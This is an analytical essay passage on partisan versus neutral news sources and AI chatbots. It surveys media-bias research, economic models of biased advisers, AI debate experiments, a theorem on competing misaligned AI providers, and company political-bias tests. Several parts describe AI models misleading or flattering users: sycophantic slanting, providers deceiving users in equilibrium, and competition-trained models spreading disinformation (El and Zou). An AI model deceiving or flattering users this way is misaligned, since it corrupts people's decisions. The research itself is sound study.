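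Martin and Yurukoglu then simulated elections without Fox News and estimated that the Republican vote share would have been about 0.5 points lower in 2000, 3.6 points lower in 2004 and 6.3 points lower in 2008. The later figures depend heavily on their model, because they extrapolate from the effect of a few minutes' viewing to the removal of a whole channel. The direct estimate is more reliable, and it is still much larger than any effect found in the studies of party newspapers.

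The Republican newspapers told readers which party they supported, whereas Fox's slogan for its first two decades was "Fair and Balanced". This contrast fits the idea that disclosure protects people, but it doesn't prove it, since television and newspapers differ in many other ways and most viewers surely knew Fox's political leaning by 2008.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what viewers learned or failed to learn, which the vote studies don't show. Their paper, *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, reports a field experiment with 763 regular Fox News viewers in September 2020. They picked about 300 at random and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week, with quizzes to check that they were paying attention. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan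 filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), the participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans.

After a month, those paid to watch CNN were 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better. They were 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden were elected. They also rated Donald Trump lower. Their party identification and their views on race, climate change and policing did not change.

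Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network chooses what to report based on whether it helps its side. A viewer can reason carefully about everything on screen and still end up with a lopsided picture. Viewers also have trouble noticing the filtering. In the experiment, people who had watched CNN became less likely to agree that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, apparently because they had needed a second source to see what Fox left out.

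CNN filters its coverage too, so the experiment tested the effect of adding the other side's channel and provides little evidence about the effect of an impartial one. Broockman and Kalla chose Fox viewers because Trump was president, and planned to do the reverse under a Democrat. According to Truth or Fiction, some participants recorded Fox and watched it later, which would make the measured effects smaller than those of a complete switch.

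When Broockman and Kalla surveyed the participants again about two months later, most had gone back to their old viewing habits, and the differences between the groups had largely disappeared.

### Public broadcasting and political knowledge

An impartial broadcaster with a large audience might prevent such gaps from opening. In *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (2009), James Curran, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues analyzed news content and surveyed about a thousand people in each of four countries: the United States, where television is mostly commercial; Britain; and Denmark and Finland, where public broadcasters are strongest. Fewer than four in ten Americans could identify the Kyoto climate agreement, compared with about six in ten Britons and more than eight in ten Danes and Finns. The gap in knowledge between more and less educated people was also widest in the United States.

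A comparison of four countries cannot establish the cause, because Denmark and Finland also differ from the United States in schooling and income inequality, and small countries have more reason to follow foreign affairs. In *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013), Stuart Soroka and colleagues therefore compared people within countries, matching viewers of public news with similar viewers of commercial news. Public news viewers knew more about current affairs on average, but the advantage varied with the broadcaster's legal independence, public funding and audience share. Matching only removes differences that the survey measured, so people already curious about politics may still have been more likely to choose public news.

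It is also unclear how much impartiality contributes to what viewers learn. Public broadcasters tend to show more serious news, often when many people are watching, and a partisan channel with the same schedule might teach its viewers nearly as much. I think this research supports having a well-funded, independent source that most people use, but only indirectly supports making that source neutral.

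### Measuring pluralism

A country could have many outlets and still offer little choice. Suppose one owner's channel has 91% of the audience and nine others have 1% each. Squaring and adding the shares gives 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829, and dividing 1 by this gives an "effective number" of about 1.2 outlets. Four channels with 25% each have an effective number of 4. This measure does not account for common ownership. In 2018, owners friendly to the Hungarian government handed more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, but the titles all still existed, so counting them would not have shown the change.

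The Media Pluralism Monitor, a project of the European University Institute in Florence, tries to capture more. Experts in each country answer about 200 questions, which the researchers turn into risk scores from 0 to 100%. The questions cover four areas:

- legal protection for journalists and free expression
- the market, including how concentrated ownership is and whether the public can find out who the owners are
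- independence from politicians, including that of public broadcasters
- access to the media for minorities, women and local communities

The Monitor relies partly on expert judgment. It measures risks to pluralism more than what people watch, so a country could score well even if each of its citizens watched only one channel.

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, follows similar reasoning. News outlets must disclose their owners, and governments must consider how media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence. Public broadcasters must offer a range of views impartially, but private outlets may take sides. Counting twenty chatbots with different politics as twenty sources when one company owns them all would repeat the Hungarian mistake with AI.

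### A mixed system for AI

A British-style arrangement would expect the most widely used assistants to be neutral and let others declare a viewpoint. Their reach is a better reason for this than scarcity, since a new partisan chatbot doesn't take a broadcast frequency away from anyone. Omissions do the most harm in a source that tens of millions of people use by default, and political opponents are also most likely to find the same facts there.

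The example of GB News suggests that the hard part is keeping impartial and partisan channels separate. If its critics are right, its viewers get a partisan channel that is legally required to be impartial, which is worse than either an impartial channel or an openly partisan one. AI developers could avoid this by either claiming neutrality for each product and having it tested, or stating its outlook. The testing should not depend on user complaints, because users who like a chatbot's answers are unlikely to complain about them. Testers could instead put the same thousand questions to every chatbot, which is much easier than watching every channel.

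A neutrality requirement would also need something like the Fairness Doctrine's neglected duty to cover controversial issues. Otherwise the easiest way for an assistant to be balanced on abortion is to refuse to discuss it, much as a radio station could avoid controversy by playing music.

The largest difficulty is that a neutral source only helps people who use it. Broockman and Kalla had to pay their participants to change channels, and most went back when the money stopped. A mixed system for AI would probably work best if the neutral assistant were already on people's phones and in their search engines, so that even committed partisans came across it. But this would concentrate influence in the company that supplied the assistant.

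## Economic models of biased outlets and advisers

Partisan newspapers and television have done both good and harm, but their history rarely shows why, because prices, audiences and laws all changed at once. Economists have studied the question with simplified models, where they can change one thing at a time. Several of these models favor biased sources over neutral ones, but each relies on an assumption that doesn't always hold for AI.

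### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that an adviser's bias can be useful. If an adviser who nearly always favors a certain kind of proposal advises against one, they have probably seen something seriously wrong with it. A neutral adviser opposes such proposals more often and for smaller reasons, so their opposition is weaker evidence of a serious flaw.

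Suppose a voter is deciding on a rent control ballot measure and thinks it equally likely to be good or bad by her own standards. She can ask a neutral model or a progressive one that is biased toward rent control. Both have the same facts, but it takes stronger evidence against the measure for the progressive model to recommend a "no" vote.

| | Neutral model | Progressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Advises "no" if the measure is bad | 80% | 40% |
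| Advises "no" if the measure is good | 20% | 3% |
| Chance the measure is bad after a "no" | 80% | 93% |
| Chance the measure is good after a "yes" | 80% | 62% |

The last two rows follow from Bayes' rule. For a "no" from the progressive model,

P(bad | no) = (0.40 × 0.5) / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 0.93

The progressive model's "no" is stronger evidence than the neutral model's, but its "yes" is much weaker. If the voter always follows the neutral model, she votes correctly 80% of the time, compared with about 69% if she always follows the progressive one. An undecided voter should therefore choose the neutral model.

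This changes if she already leans strongly one way. Suppose she starts out 85% sure that the measure is good. A "no" from the neutral model lowers this to 59%, so she votes for the measure whatever that model says. A "no" from the progressive model lowers it to 30%, so she votes against the measure. Following the progressive model raises her chance of voting correctly from 85% to about 88%. Calvert concluded that a rational person should sometimes choose sources that share her leaning, even if biased advice is no cheaper and she gets no pleasure from it. Choosing politically like-minded sources is therefore not always a sign of a closed mind.

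*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) explains this as a kind of delegation. A person who follows a yes-or-no recommendation has in effect handed over the decision, so she wants an adviser with the same threshold for saying yes as her own.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, calculate how much bias is useful. A project is worth p + ε to a policymaker, where p is her own leaning and ε is an unknown effect, equally likely to be anywhere from −t to t. An adviser with leaning a knows ε and recommends the project if a + ε is positive. As long as she follows the advice, her average gain is

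[p(t + a) + ½(t² − a²)] / 2t

If t is 10 and p is 4, she gains 4 on average by going ahead without advice. A neutral adviser (a = 0) raises this to 4.5, and one who shares her leaning (a = 4) raises it to 4.9, the maximum. An adviser twice as keen as she is (a = 8) is as useful as a neutral one. An adviser with a leaning below −2 is useless, because they would object so often that she would ignore their objections.

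A leader who also has to win over a skeptical parliament should pick an adviser closer to parliament's view, and accept somewhat worse advice in return for being believed. Similarly, a declared-viewpoint model may be the best adviser for its own side but of little help in convincing anyone else. Like-minded advisers may also know less. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) finds that a leader may even do best to drop a loyal adviser if that keeps a better-informed but more biased one truthful.

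All these benefits require the listener to know the adviser's bias. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that newspaper readers seem to take it into account. They used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns to compare what readers said before and after their paper endorsed a candidate. The researchers gave the *New York Times* a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, and its endorsement of him persuaded less than 1% of its readers. Surprising endorsements in the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* persuaded about 3%. The evidence was weaker when the researchers allowed for separate trends in opinion among each paper's readers. Endorsements are also relatively easy to discount, since readers can see that they are political verdicts. Readers would find it much harder to adjust for a news story that never ran, which may be partly why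 Fox News had larger effects.

With AI, the listener also has to know that a surprising answer isn't just chance. If each model in the rent control example gave a random verdict one time in ten, a "no" from the progressive model would leave the voter who began at 85% still 52% sure that the measure was good, and she would vote for it. When a model rarely opposes its own side, occasional random verdicts can easily obscure its real disagreements. A model whose maker has told it never to oppose the party line would give no surprising answers at all. Users can't tell from a label such as "progressive" which kind of model they have, so they would also need to know how often, and on what grounds, it disagrees with its own side.

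### Why advocates may search harder than an investigator

The models so far assume that the adviser already has the facts. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask whether one impartial investigator or two advocates, each arguing for one side as in a court, will take the trouble to find them.

In their model, a decision maker can move policy in either of two opposite directions or leave it alone. There may be evidence for each direction, and looking for it takes effort. Evidence for only one direction justifies moving that way. If there is evidence for both directions, or for neither, she leaves policy alone. She cannot see how hard anyone searched, so she can base pay only on the decision.

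Suppose each search succeeds with probability 0.4. The investigator gets a bonus if policy changes in either direction, because a bonus for keeping the status quo would reward doing nothing. One search gives a 0.4 chance of the bonus. With two searches, the investigator gets the bonus only if exactly one succeeds, because a second find would cancel the first. The chance of that is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the second search adds only 0.08.

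An advocate gets a bonus only if her own side wins. That requires her to find evidence while her opponent finds none, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. She has no chance if she doesn't search, so searching adds 0.24 to her probability of a bonus, three times what the second search adds for the investigator.

If each search costs $10 of effort, the investigator needs a bonus of $125 to make the second search worthwhile (0.08 × $125 = $10). The decision maker then pays an average of $60 for $20 of work. With two advocates, each needs a bonus of about $42, and the decision maker pays an average of $20 in total. In general, if a search succeeds with probability x, the investigator's second search raises the chance of earning the bonus by x(1 − 2x), while an advocate's search raises it by x(1 − x). Once x reaches one half, the second search no longer raises the investigator's chance,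 so no bonus for changing policy will make the investigator look at both sides.

Relying on a single investigator works less well if evidence can be hidden. An investigator who finds evidence for both sides can collect the bonus by hiding the evidence for one of them. In the example, both searches succeed 16% of the time, and each time this concealment would lead the decision maker to change a policy that she should have left alone. With two advocates, each has a reason to reveal the evidence that the other would prefer to hide.

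In *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents even when pay can depend on the information that agents provide. This addresses the objection that the decision maker could pay for evidence instead of for decisions.

The savings on pay don't apply to AI. A model's searches require computing time, and its developer can instruct it to look for evidence on both sides. But training could recreate the investigator's problem. If human raters prefer answers that reach a clear conclusion, a model that has found a good argument for rent control could lower its score by finding an equally good one against it. Over many rounds of training, it could learn to stop after the first. Developers could avoid this by scoring the evidence for each side separately, though whoever does the scoring would need to know what evidence exists.

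A company that sells a conservative chatbot has a strong incentive to make it good at finding conservative evidence, while a company that sells a neutral one may save computing time by settling for a weak version of each side's case. However, a single company can also train one advocate for each side and show users both, so the argument for opposed advocates does not establish that they should come from different companies.

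It also assumes that evidence is verifiable. A lawyer can't win by describing a document that doesn't exist, at least if the other side checks, but language models sometimes invent sources. And a court's two advocates speak to the same judge. If progressives ask only a progressive model and conservatives only a conservative one, both models may search thoroughly, but nobody combines what they find.

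Competing advocates can even leave people less informed. In a model by Shapiro, interest groups recruit experts to represent them in the press. Recruiting is easier when experts are divided, so voters who see an expert on each side can infer that the question is open. But when the stakes are large enough, a group will find an expert even if nearly all the others disagree. Shapiro uses this to explain why voters remain uninformed about climate change. AI makes the problem worse because it can argue either side of any question equally easily. A fluent case for a position is then no evidence of how many experts accept it.

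### Readers who like to have their beliefs confirmed

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) studies outlets that have no politics of their own and only want to sell papers. It illustrates slant with two invented stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. The first, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but not the old one. The second, "Turnaround in Sight", gives the rise of 0.2 points but not the level. Neither contains a false statement, and a reader of both can work out all the figures.

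Real news stories differ in similar ways. Gentzkow and colleagues compare how three outlets opened their reports on a 2003 battle in Samarra, Iraq. Fox News put the number of Iraqis killed at "at least 54" and the *New York Times* at "as many as 54". Only Al Jazeera mentioned civilian bodies in the hospital.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers dislike slant but also dislike news that contradicts them. If the data are d and a paper adds a slant s, it reports n = d + s. A reader with belief b who pays the price P gets a benefit of

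ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

where ū is the basic value of reading the news, χ is the reader's dislike of slant and φ is their dislike of disagreement. The slant that suits this reader best is

s = φ/(φ + χ) × (b − d)

When the two dislikes are equally strong, the ideal report is halfway between the data and the reader's belief.

If readers' beliefs about the economy are spread evenly from −1 (gloomy) to +1 (cheerful) and the data are +0.2, a newspaper with no competitor aims at the middle, 0, and reports 0.1. Two competing newspapers aim at −1.5 and +1.5, beyond their most extreme readers, and report −0.65 and +0.85. They aim so far apart because similar newspapers have to compete on price, and the distance lets each charge more without losing many readers to the other.

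Averaging the two reports gives 0.1, the same as the single paper's report, so reading both helps only if the reader pools their facts. If papers slant only by leaving things out, the cheerful paper omits bad news and the gloomy one omits good news, so someone who reads both gets everything. Mullainathan and Shleifer call this person the conscientious reader. Competition gives the conscientious reader more accurate news, even though it makes the average reader's news more slanted.

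The benefit disappears when all readers share a prejudice, for example about a foreign country. Both papers then slant the same way, and competition only lowers their prices. A market of left-wing and right-wing chatbots might correct omissions on taxes or abortion, but not on subjects where American users of all parties share a mistaken belief.

Two features of the AI market could change the result. The newspapers in the model move so far apart because they compete on price, but many people use chatbots for free. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a related model by Gabszewicz and colleagues in which selling advertising makes newspapers less extreme. However, a newspaper has to choose one slant for all its readers, while a chatbot can slant its answers to suit each user. A single sycophantic assistant could therefore give everyone slanted news even without competitors.

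Above all, the benefit depends on people consulting both sides. Few newspaper readers did so in the 1920s. In this model, most chatbot users have no reason to do so either, however easy it is, because they prefer to hear that they are right.

### Outlets that want to seem reliable

Slant can also arise when readers want only the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), start from the fact that readers often can't check a report, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports sound plausible. This is reasonable, because an accurate source more often agrees with what is probably true. But it gives an outlet that cares about its reputation a reason to hold back surprising news.

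A simple version of the model in Gentzkow and colleagues' survey shows how much. Readers think that one of two possible situations is true with probability p, and an ordinary outlet's information is right with probability π. When its information contradicts the readers, the outlet reverses it with probability

b = (2p − 1)(1 − π) / [p(1 − π) + π(1 − p)]

If readers are 70% sure and the outlet's information is right 80% of the time, b is 0.08 / 0.38, or about 21%, so the outlet reports roughly one in five unwelcome findings as the opposite. If the information is right 90% of the time, b falls to about 12%. If readers have no prior opinion, b is zero.

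This slant makes readers worse off, and it may hurt outlets too, because their news becomes less valuable. The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth later, and disappears if they always learn it. This may be why weather reports and sports results are less slanted than reports on the effects of an economic stimulus. Competition also reduces slant, since a rival's report can expose a false one.

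The effect of competition therefore depends on where slant comes from. Competition increases slant in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, because readers enjoy it, and reduces it in Gentzkow and Shapiro's, because they don't. It also reduces slant that comes from owners trying to influence readers who only want accurate news. Those readers choose the less distorted outlet, so each owner has to try to distort less than the other, even if both have the same politics. A recent theorem gives conditions under which competition between misaligned AI models can also benefit a user. Demand for slant and demand for accuracy probably both exist among chatbot users, often in the same person, who might want the truth about a medicine and reassurance about a favorite politician.

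The reputation model also implies a risk for neutral assistants. If human raters score unfamiliar claims as less accurate, training will push an assistant toward what the raters already believe, even if neither they nor the developer wants any slant. On topics nobody can check, a neutral assistant could repeat the conventional view because it sounds reliable.

### Two AI debaters or one adviser

AI researchers have tested something close to Dewatripont and Tirole's comparison. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than they do. Later experiments usually compared debate with a single "consultant" who argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

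Early results were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that giving people one short argument for each of two answers to hard reading questions did not make them more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues let human debaters go back and forth and quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single consultant. About half the errors with consultants happened because the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence, a problem that an opponent should correct.

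In 2024 Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with the consultant on every task. But they reliably did better with debate than alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

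In the test closest to politics, Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). Those who heard two opposed models were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard one, depending on the topic. On Covid-19, people with mainstream views gained about 15 points, while skeptics, who began with mistaken beliefs, gained about 5.

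These experiments support hearing two partisans instead of one, but they provide little evidence on whether two partisans are better than a neutral assistant. The researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, so it is not neutral. They also make sure that the judge hears both sides, which a market does not guarantee. Most of the questions have a known right answer, unlike the question of whether the death penalty is moral.

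*Biased advice* studied both unbiased human advisers and ones with conflicts of interest. Telling laypeople about an adviser's conflict improved their decisions when they could also consult an unbiased adviser, but it could hurt them when the conflicted adviser's advice happened to be sound. Having an unbiased adviser mattered more than anything else in the study, but laypeople were poor judges of when they needed one. A market might therefore supply too little neutral advice, even if that would help people most.

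## A proof that competing misaligned models can serve a user

Whether competition helps people who rely on biased sources depends partly on how the biases differ. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, first posted in September 2025, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) state an exact condition. If a market of AI models meets it, a user can do about as well as she would with a model whose goals exactly matched hers, even if no such model exists.

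The user chooses an action a without knowing the state of the world y. In a vote on rent control, a is her vote and y is what the measure would do. Her utility u(a, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how good the result is by her own standards. Each of k AI providers has information that she lacks and its own utility Uᵢ(a, y). Providers care about how she votes, whether or not she is their customer.

Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model replies to anything the user might write. This represents training and releasing a model. The user learns the rules, in practice by trying the models, then questions the models and votes. The rules form a Nash equilibrium if no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs.

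### Biases that cancel out

The condition is that there are weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The convex hull of the providers' utilities is the set of all their weighted averages. Apart from the constant, the user's utility must be within a small distance ε of this set. The weights must exist, but nobody needs to know them.

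Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who uses medical models made by drug companies. Each model favors better treatments but also its own company's drugs. If there are two companies and each model adds 0.2 for its own drug, the average adds 0.1 to either drug, and c removes it. This works only if every option has a sponsor. If the best treatment is exercise, the average adds 0.1 to both drugs and nothing to exercise, so a bias toward prescribing a drug remains.

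In the rent control vote, suppose that two providers want what the user wants, plus a bias that applies if she votes no. It is −0.6 for the left-leaning provider and +0.4 for the right-leaning one. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 cancel the bias:

0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0

If the biases were −0.6 and −0.2 instead, every weighted average would lie between them, so none could be zero.

To see why canceling matters, suppose both models mislead the user, and that an honest model would raise her utility by 0.05 and make her 30 percentage points more likely to vote no. The left-leaning provider would lose by switching to an honest model, since 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.13. But the right-leaning provider would gain 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.17, so it switches and the user gets the truth. If honesty made her less likely to vote no, the left-leaning provider would switch instead. Since one of them always gains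 by switching, misleading her cannot be an equilibrium. If both providers leaned left, with biases of −0.6 and −0.2, even the milder one would lose slightly by switching (0.05 − 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.01), and both models would go on misleading her.

The condition fails when both providers are pure propagandists, one wanting only "yes" votes and the other only "no" votes, whatever the measure would do. The user's utility depends on the measure's effects, but no average of the providers' utilities does. For the condition to hold, a provider can always want its own side to win, but it must want this more when its side is right.

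Collina and colleagues give a courtroom example. A prosecutor values convicting a guilty person at 2 and an innocent one at 1, while a defense lawyer values acquitting an innocent person at 2 and a guilty one at 1. Their utilities add up to exactly the judge's, so the condition holds. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which is just few enough guilty ones for the judge to acquit everyone he vouches for. The judge then scores 5/3 on average instead of the possible 2. The prosecutor could double his average payoff, from 2/3 to 4/3, by revealing who is guilty. Hearing two opposed sides is therefore not enough unless they also respond to each other.

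### Three versions of the theorem

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result, for three kinds of user.

One user questions every model and combines what she learns. The proof assumes that a perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action given everything she and the models know, for instance by sharing all its information. If V is the utility she would get from such a model, she gets at least V − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium. When the biases are −0.6 and −0.2, the smallest possible ε is 0.1, so her utility could be up to 0.2 below V.

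A less calculating user tells the models in every round how good she currently expects each action to be. At the end she usually picks one of the better-looking actions, but not always the best. For her, an aligned model only has to be able to teach her roughly how good each action is. The proof secures this by assuming that her information and the models' are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful. She then gets at least

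OPT − 2ε − (estimation error) − ln(n)/λ

where OPT is what she could achieve with everyone's information, n is the number of actions and λ is how consistently she picks the best-looking one. With two actions and a λ of 20, the last term is only about 0.035. The estimation error is a much bigger problem. One part of it is 10ζ^(1/3), with ζ = √(3n/(Kδ)), where K is the number of rounds and δ is the chance that she and the model fail to agree. With two actions and a δ of 5%, this part falls to 0.05 only after about 8 quadrillion rounds. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the proof does not establish that they do.

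The last user tries all the models and then uses only the one that gives her the highest utility on average. She gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium, with no assumptions about who knows what. This version of the result is the strongest and the closest to how people choose a chatbot.

### What the experiments tested

Collina and colleagues first tested whether weighted averages of models come closer to a person's values than any single model. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 scenarios as "an everyday person with common sense" and treated its ratings as the user's. They created 100 imperfect copies of this person by rewording the prompt. For MovieLens, the target was the average rating real people gave each film.

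| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in squared error, compared with the best single model | about 52% | about 75% |
| Models with a weight above zero, out of 100 | about 18 | about 26 |

These weights did not have to add up to 1. When they were required to, the cuts were about 52% and 71%. A simple average did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single model. Results were similar when the models had distinct outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate.

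They also used OpinionQA, which contains answers to Pew survey questions from Americans and nine language models. For each of four surveys, they picked 50 respondents at random and tried to match each person's answers using the models' answers. The best weighted combination of models consistently came closer than the best single model, and adding more models generally improved the match.

These tests support the idea behind the condition more than the condition itself. They measure average error, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states. An error can also still be large after it is halved. In the ETHICS test, the same language model simulated the user and the providers, so any bias built into that model would have gone unnoticed.

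Another experiment, which used no language models, computed equilibria for small tables of made-up or film-based utilities, with up to six providers and a single message. The user's utility was always at least V − 2ε and usually higher. Adding a second provider usually helped her considerably.

### Choosing a model by benefit or by agreement

For models with declared viewpoints, the result holds only if the user consults all the models or picks the one that leads her to the best decisions. If she picks the one that agrees with her, a provider can attract her by agreeing with her, and the argument for honesty fails. The guarantee can therefore fail when users choose models that share their politics, even if the biases in the market are perfectly balanced.

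In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences, a kind of competition that the theorem rules out by assumption. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The size of the effect may not carry over to real voters.

A user who wants to make the best decisions may still be unable to tell which model helps her do so. A doctor can see whether patients recover, but a voter rarely learns whether she voted correctly by her own standards. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), which studies competing recommendation platforms, uses each person's past choices to correct what the platforms report. People have a history of choosing films, but hardly any history of voting on ballot measures.

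The theorem also assumes that users draw the right conclusions from what they hear, that providers find an equilibrium, and that the rules of the conversation stay fixed. Companies update their models often, and Collina and colleagues accept that a theory without fixed rules may better suit future AI agents. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which studies a single misaligned adviser, calls broad claims about equilibria among many advisers "delicate".

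### Many users and private answers

The original theorem concerns one user's utility. If she values comfort more than being right, the market gives her comfort. The theorem does not require two users with different values to end up believing the same facts.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many users who want different things. If providers can give each user a different model, and the providers' biases cancel out for each user separately, every user does nearly as well as they would with an aligned model. If each provider has to offer everyone the same public model, the guarantee can fail completely.

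Suppose two campaigns build chatbots for two voters, who would rather stay home than guess. The first campaign gains 1/3 if voter A picks the candidate who suits her best, and 2/3 if voter B stays home. For the second campaign, the voters' roles are reversed. If both chatbots are useless, both voters stay home and each campaign gets 2/3. A campaign that made its chatbot informative would help both voters and get only 1/3, so neither does. With personalized chatbots, the first campaign informs A and the second informs B. Both voters are then better off, although each campaign gets only 1/3.

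This result is awkward for anyone who wants both good individual advice and a shared basis of fact. The stronger guarantee is for personalized chatbots, whose private answers are hard for rivals to check. The guarantee for public models needs the stricter condition that each provider's utility is roughly a weighted sum of its users' utilities, with no negative weights.

### Models that share a lean

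If all the leading models lean the same way, the condition fails for users who don't share that lean, no matter how many models there are. Collina and colleagues tested a version of this with OpinionQA, treating ideological groups as the users. The "Very Conservative" group was consistently the hardest to match with any combination of models.

In theory, one provider on the other side is enough, even if it has few customers, because the weights in the condition are not market shares. This is an argument for letting openly partisan models into a market with a common lean. But the new model must also be well informed. When providers have different information, the follow-up guarantees only what a user could learn from the information shared by all the providers needed to balance the biases. If the only conservative model has little information about housing, the guarantee on rent control is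 weak.

If the user chooses one model for all her questions, the same weights also have to work for all of them. Suppose the biases on the death penalty are −0.6 and +0.9, rather than −0.6 and +0.4. The weights that cancel the bias on rent control then leave a bias of 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.9 = +0.3 on the death penalty. One model on the left and one on the right may therefore not be enough.

If a neutral assistant in this market has the same goals as the user and no bias of its own, it satisfies the condition with a weight of 1, whatever the other models are like.

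### Diversity when models learn from one another

The theorem takes the models' knowledge as given. But developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and repeating this can make models less accurate and narrow their range of ideas, a process called knowledge collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Hodel and West tested whether using several different models slows this process.

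The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they had not trained on. They ran the experiment with two models, OPT-125M and GPT-2.

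A single model trained on all the text did best only in averages over the first two or three rounds. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text to train on, but it improved while the single model got worse. With models nearly three times as large, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16. Mixing in 10% human-written text at each round reduced the collapse but barely changed the best number of models.

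Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from its own output but can learn from the output of a model trained on different text. Adding a second copy trained on the same text did not prevent the collapse, which is a reason to doubt that partisan chatbots would help if they differed only in their instructions.

The evidence for political diversity is indirect. These models are thousands of times smaller than current chatbots, and they were tested on text that never changed, whereas human knowledge does change. The researchers also split the text at random, so no model reflected a particular viewpoint. A progressive and a conservative chatbot might differ a great deal on abortion but hardly at all on chemistry, where their shared errors could still build up.

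Even on politics, different viewpoints do not guarantee a wide range of arguments. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) point out in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that a system can represent every group and still offer only a little of what each group knows. When they asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they got only Euclid's proof, though mathematicians know at least 200. Partisan chatbots could similarly repeat one stock argument for each side of the rent control debate.

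## How neutral assistants are defined, built and tested

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to offer an unbiased model, which would make it matter less whether other models' biases cancel out. Perfect neutrality may be impossible, but each company has written down what it aims for instead and built a test for it.

### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control. In its test, described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), an answer counts as biased if the model does any of the following:

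- dismisses the user's political view, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- echoes and amplifies the user's political stance
- presents a political opinion as its own
- favors one side where several views are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refuses a political question without a good reason

The first two pull against each other. If a user writes that migrants are invading the country, ChatGPT should neither scold nor cheer.

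Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) has similar aims. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, and it should give several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for one side, Claude should usually make it, and well enough that people on that side would recognize it as their own. (This standard is called the Ideological Turing Test.)

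Anthropic pursues these aims partly through the system prompt, standing instructions added before each conversation with Claude in Anthropic's own app. The company also rewards Claude during training for answers that fit certain written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

Both policies allow the assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, to argue one side on request. Businesses that build on Claude can also configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A conservative magazine could therefore build an openly conservative chatbot on Claude, even though Anthropic aims for neutrality.

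### How the companies grade themselves

OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with questions worded in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than older models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

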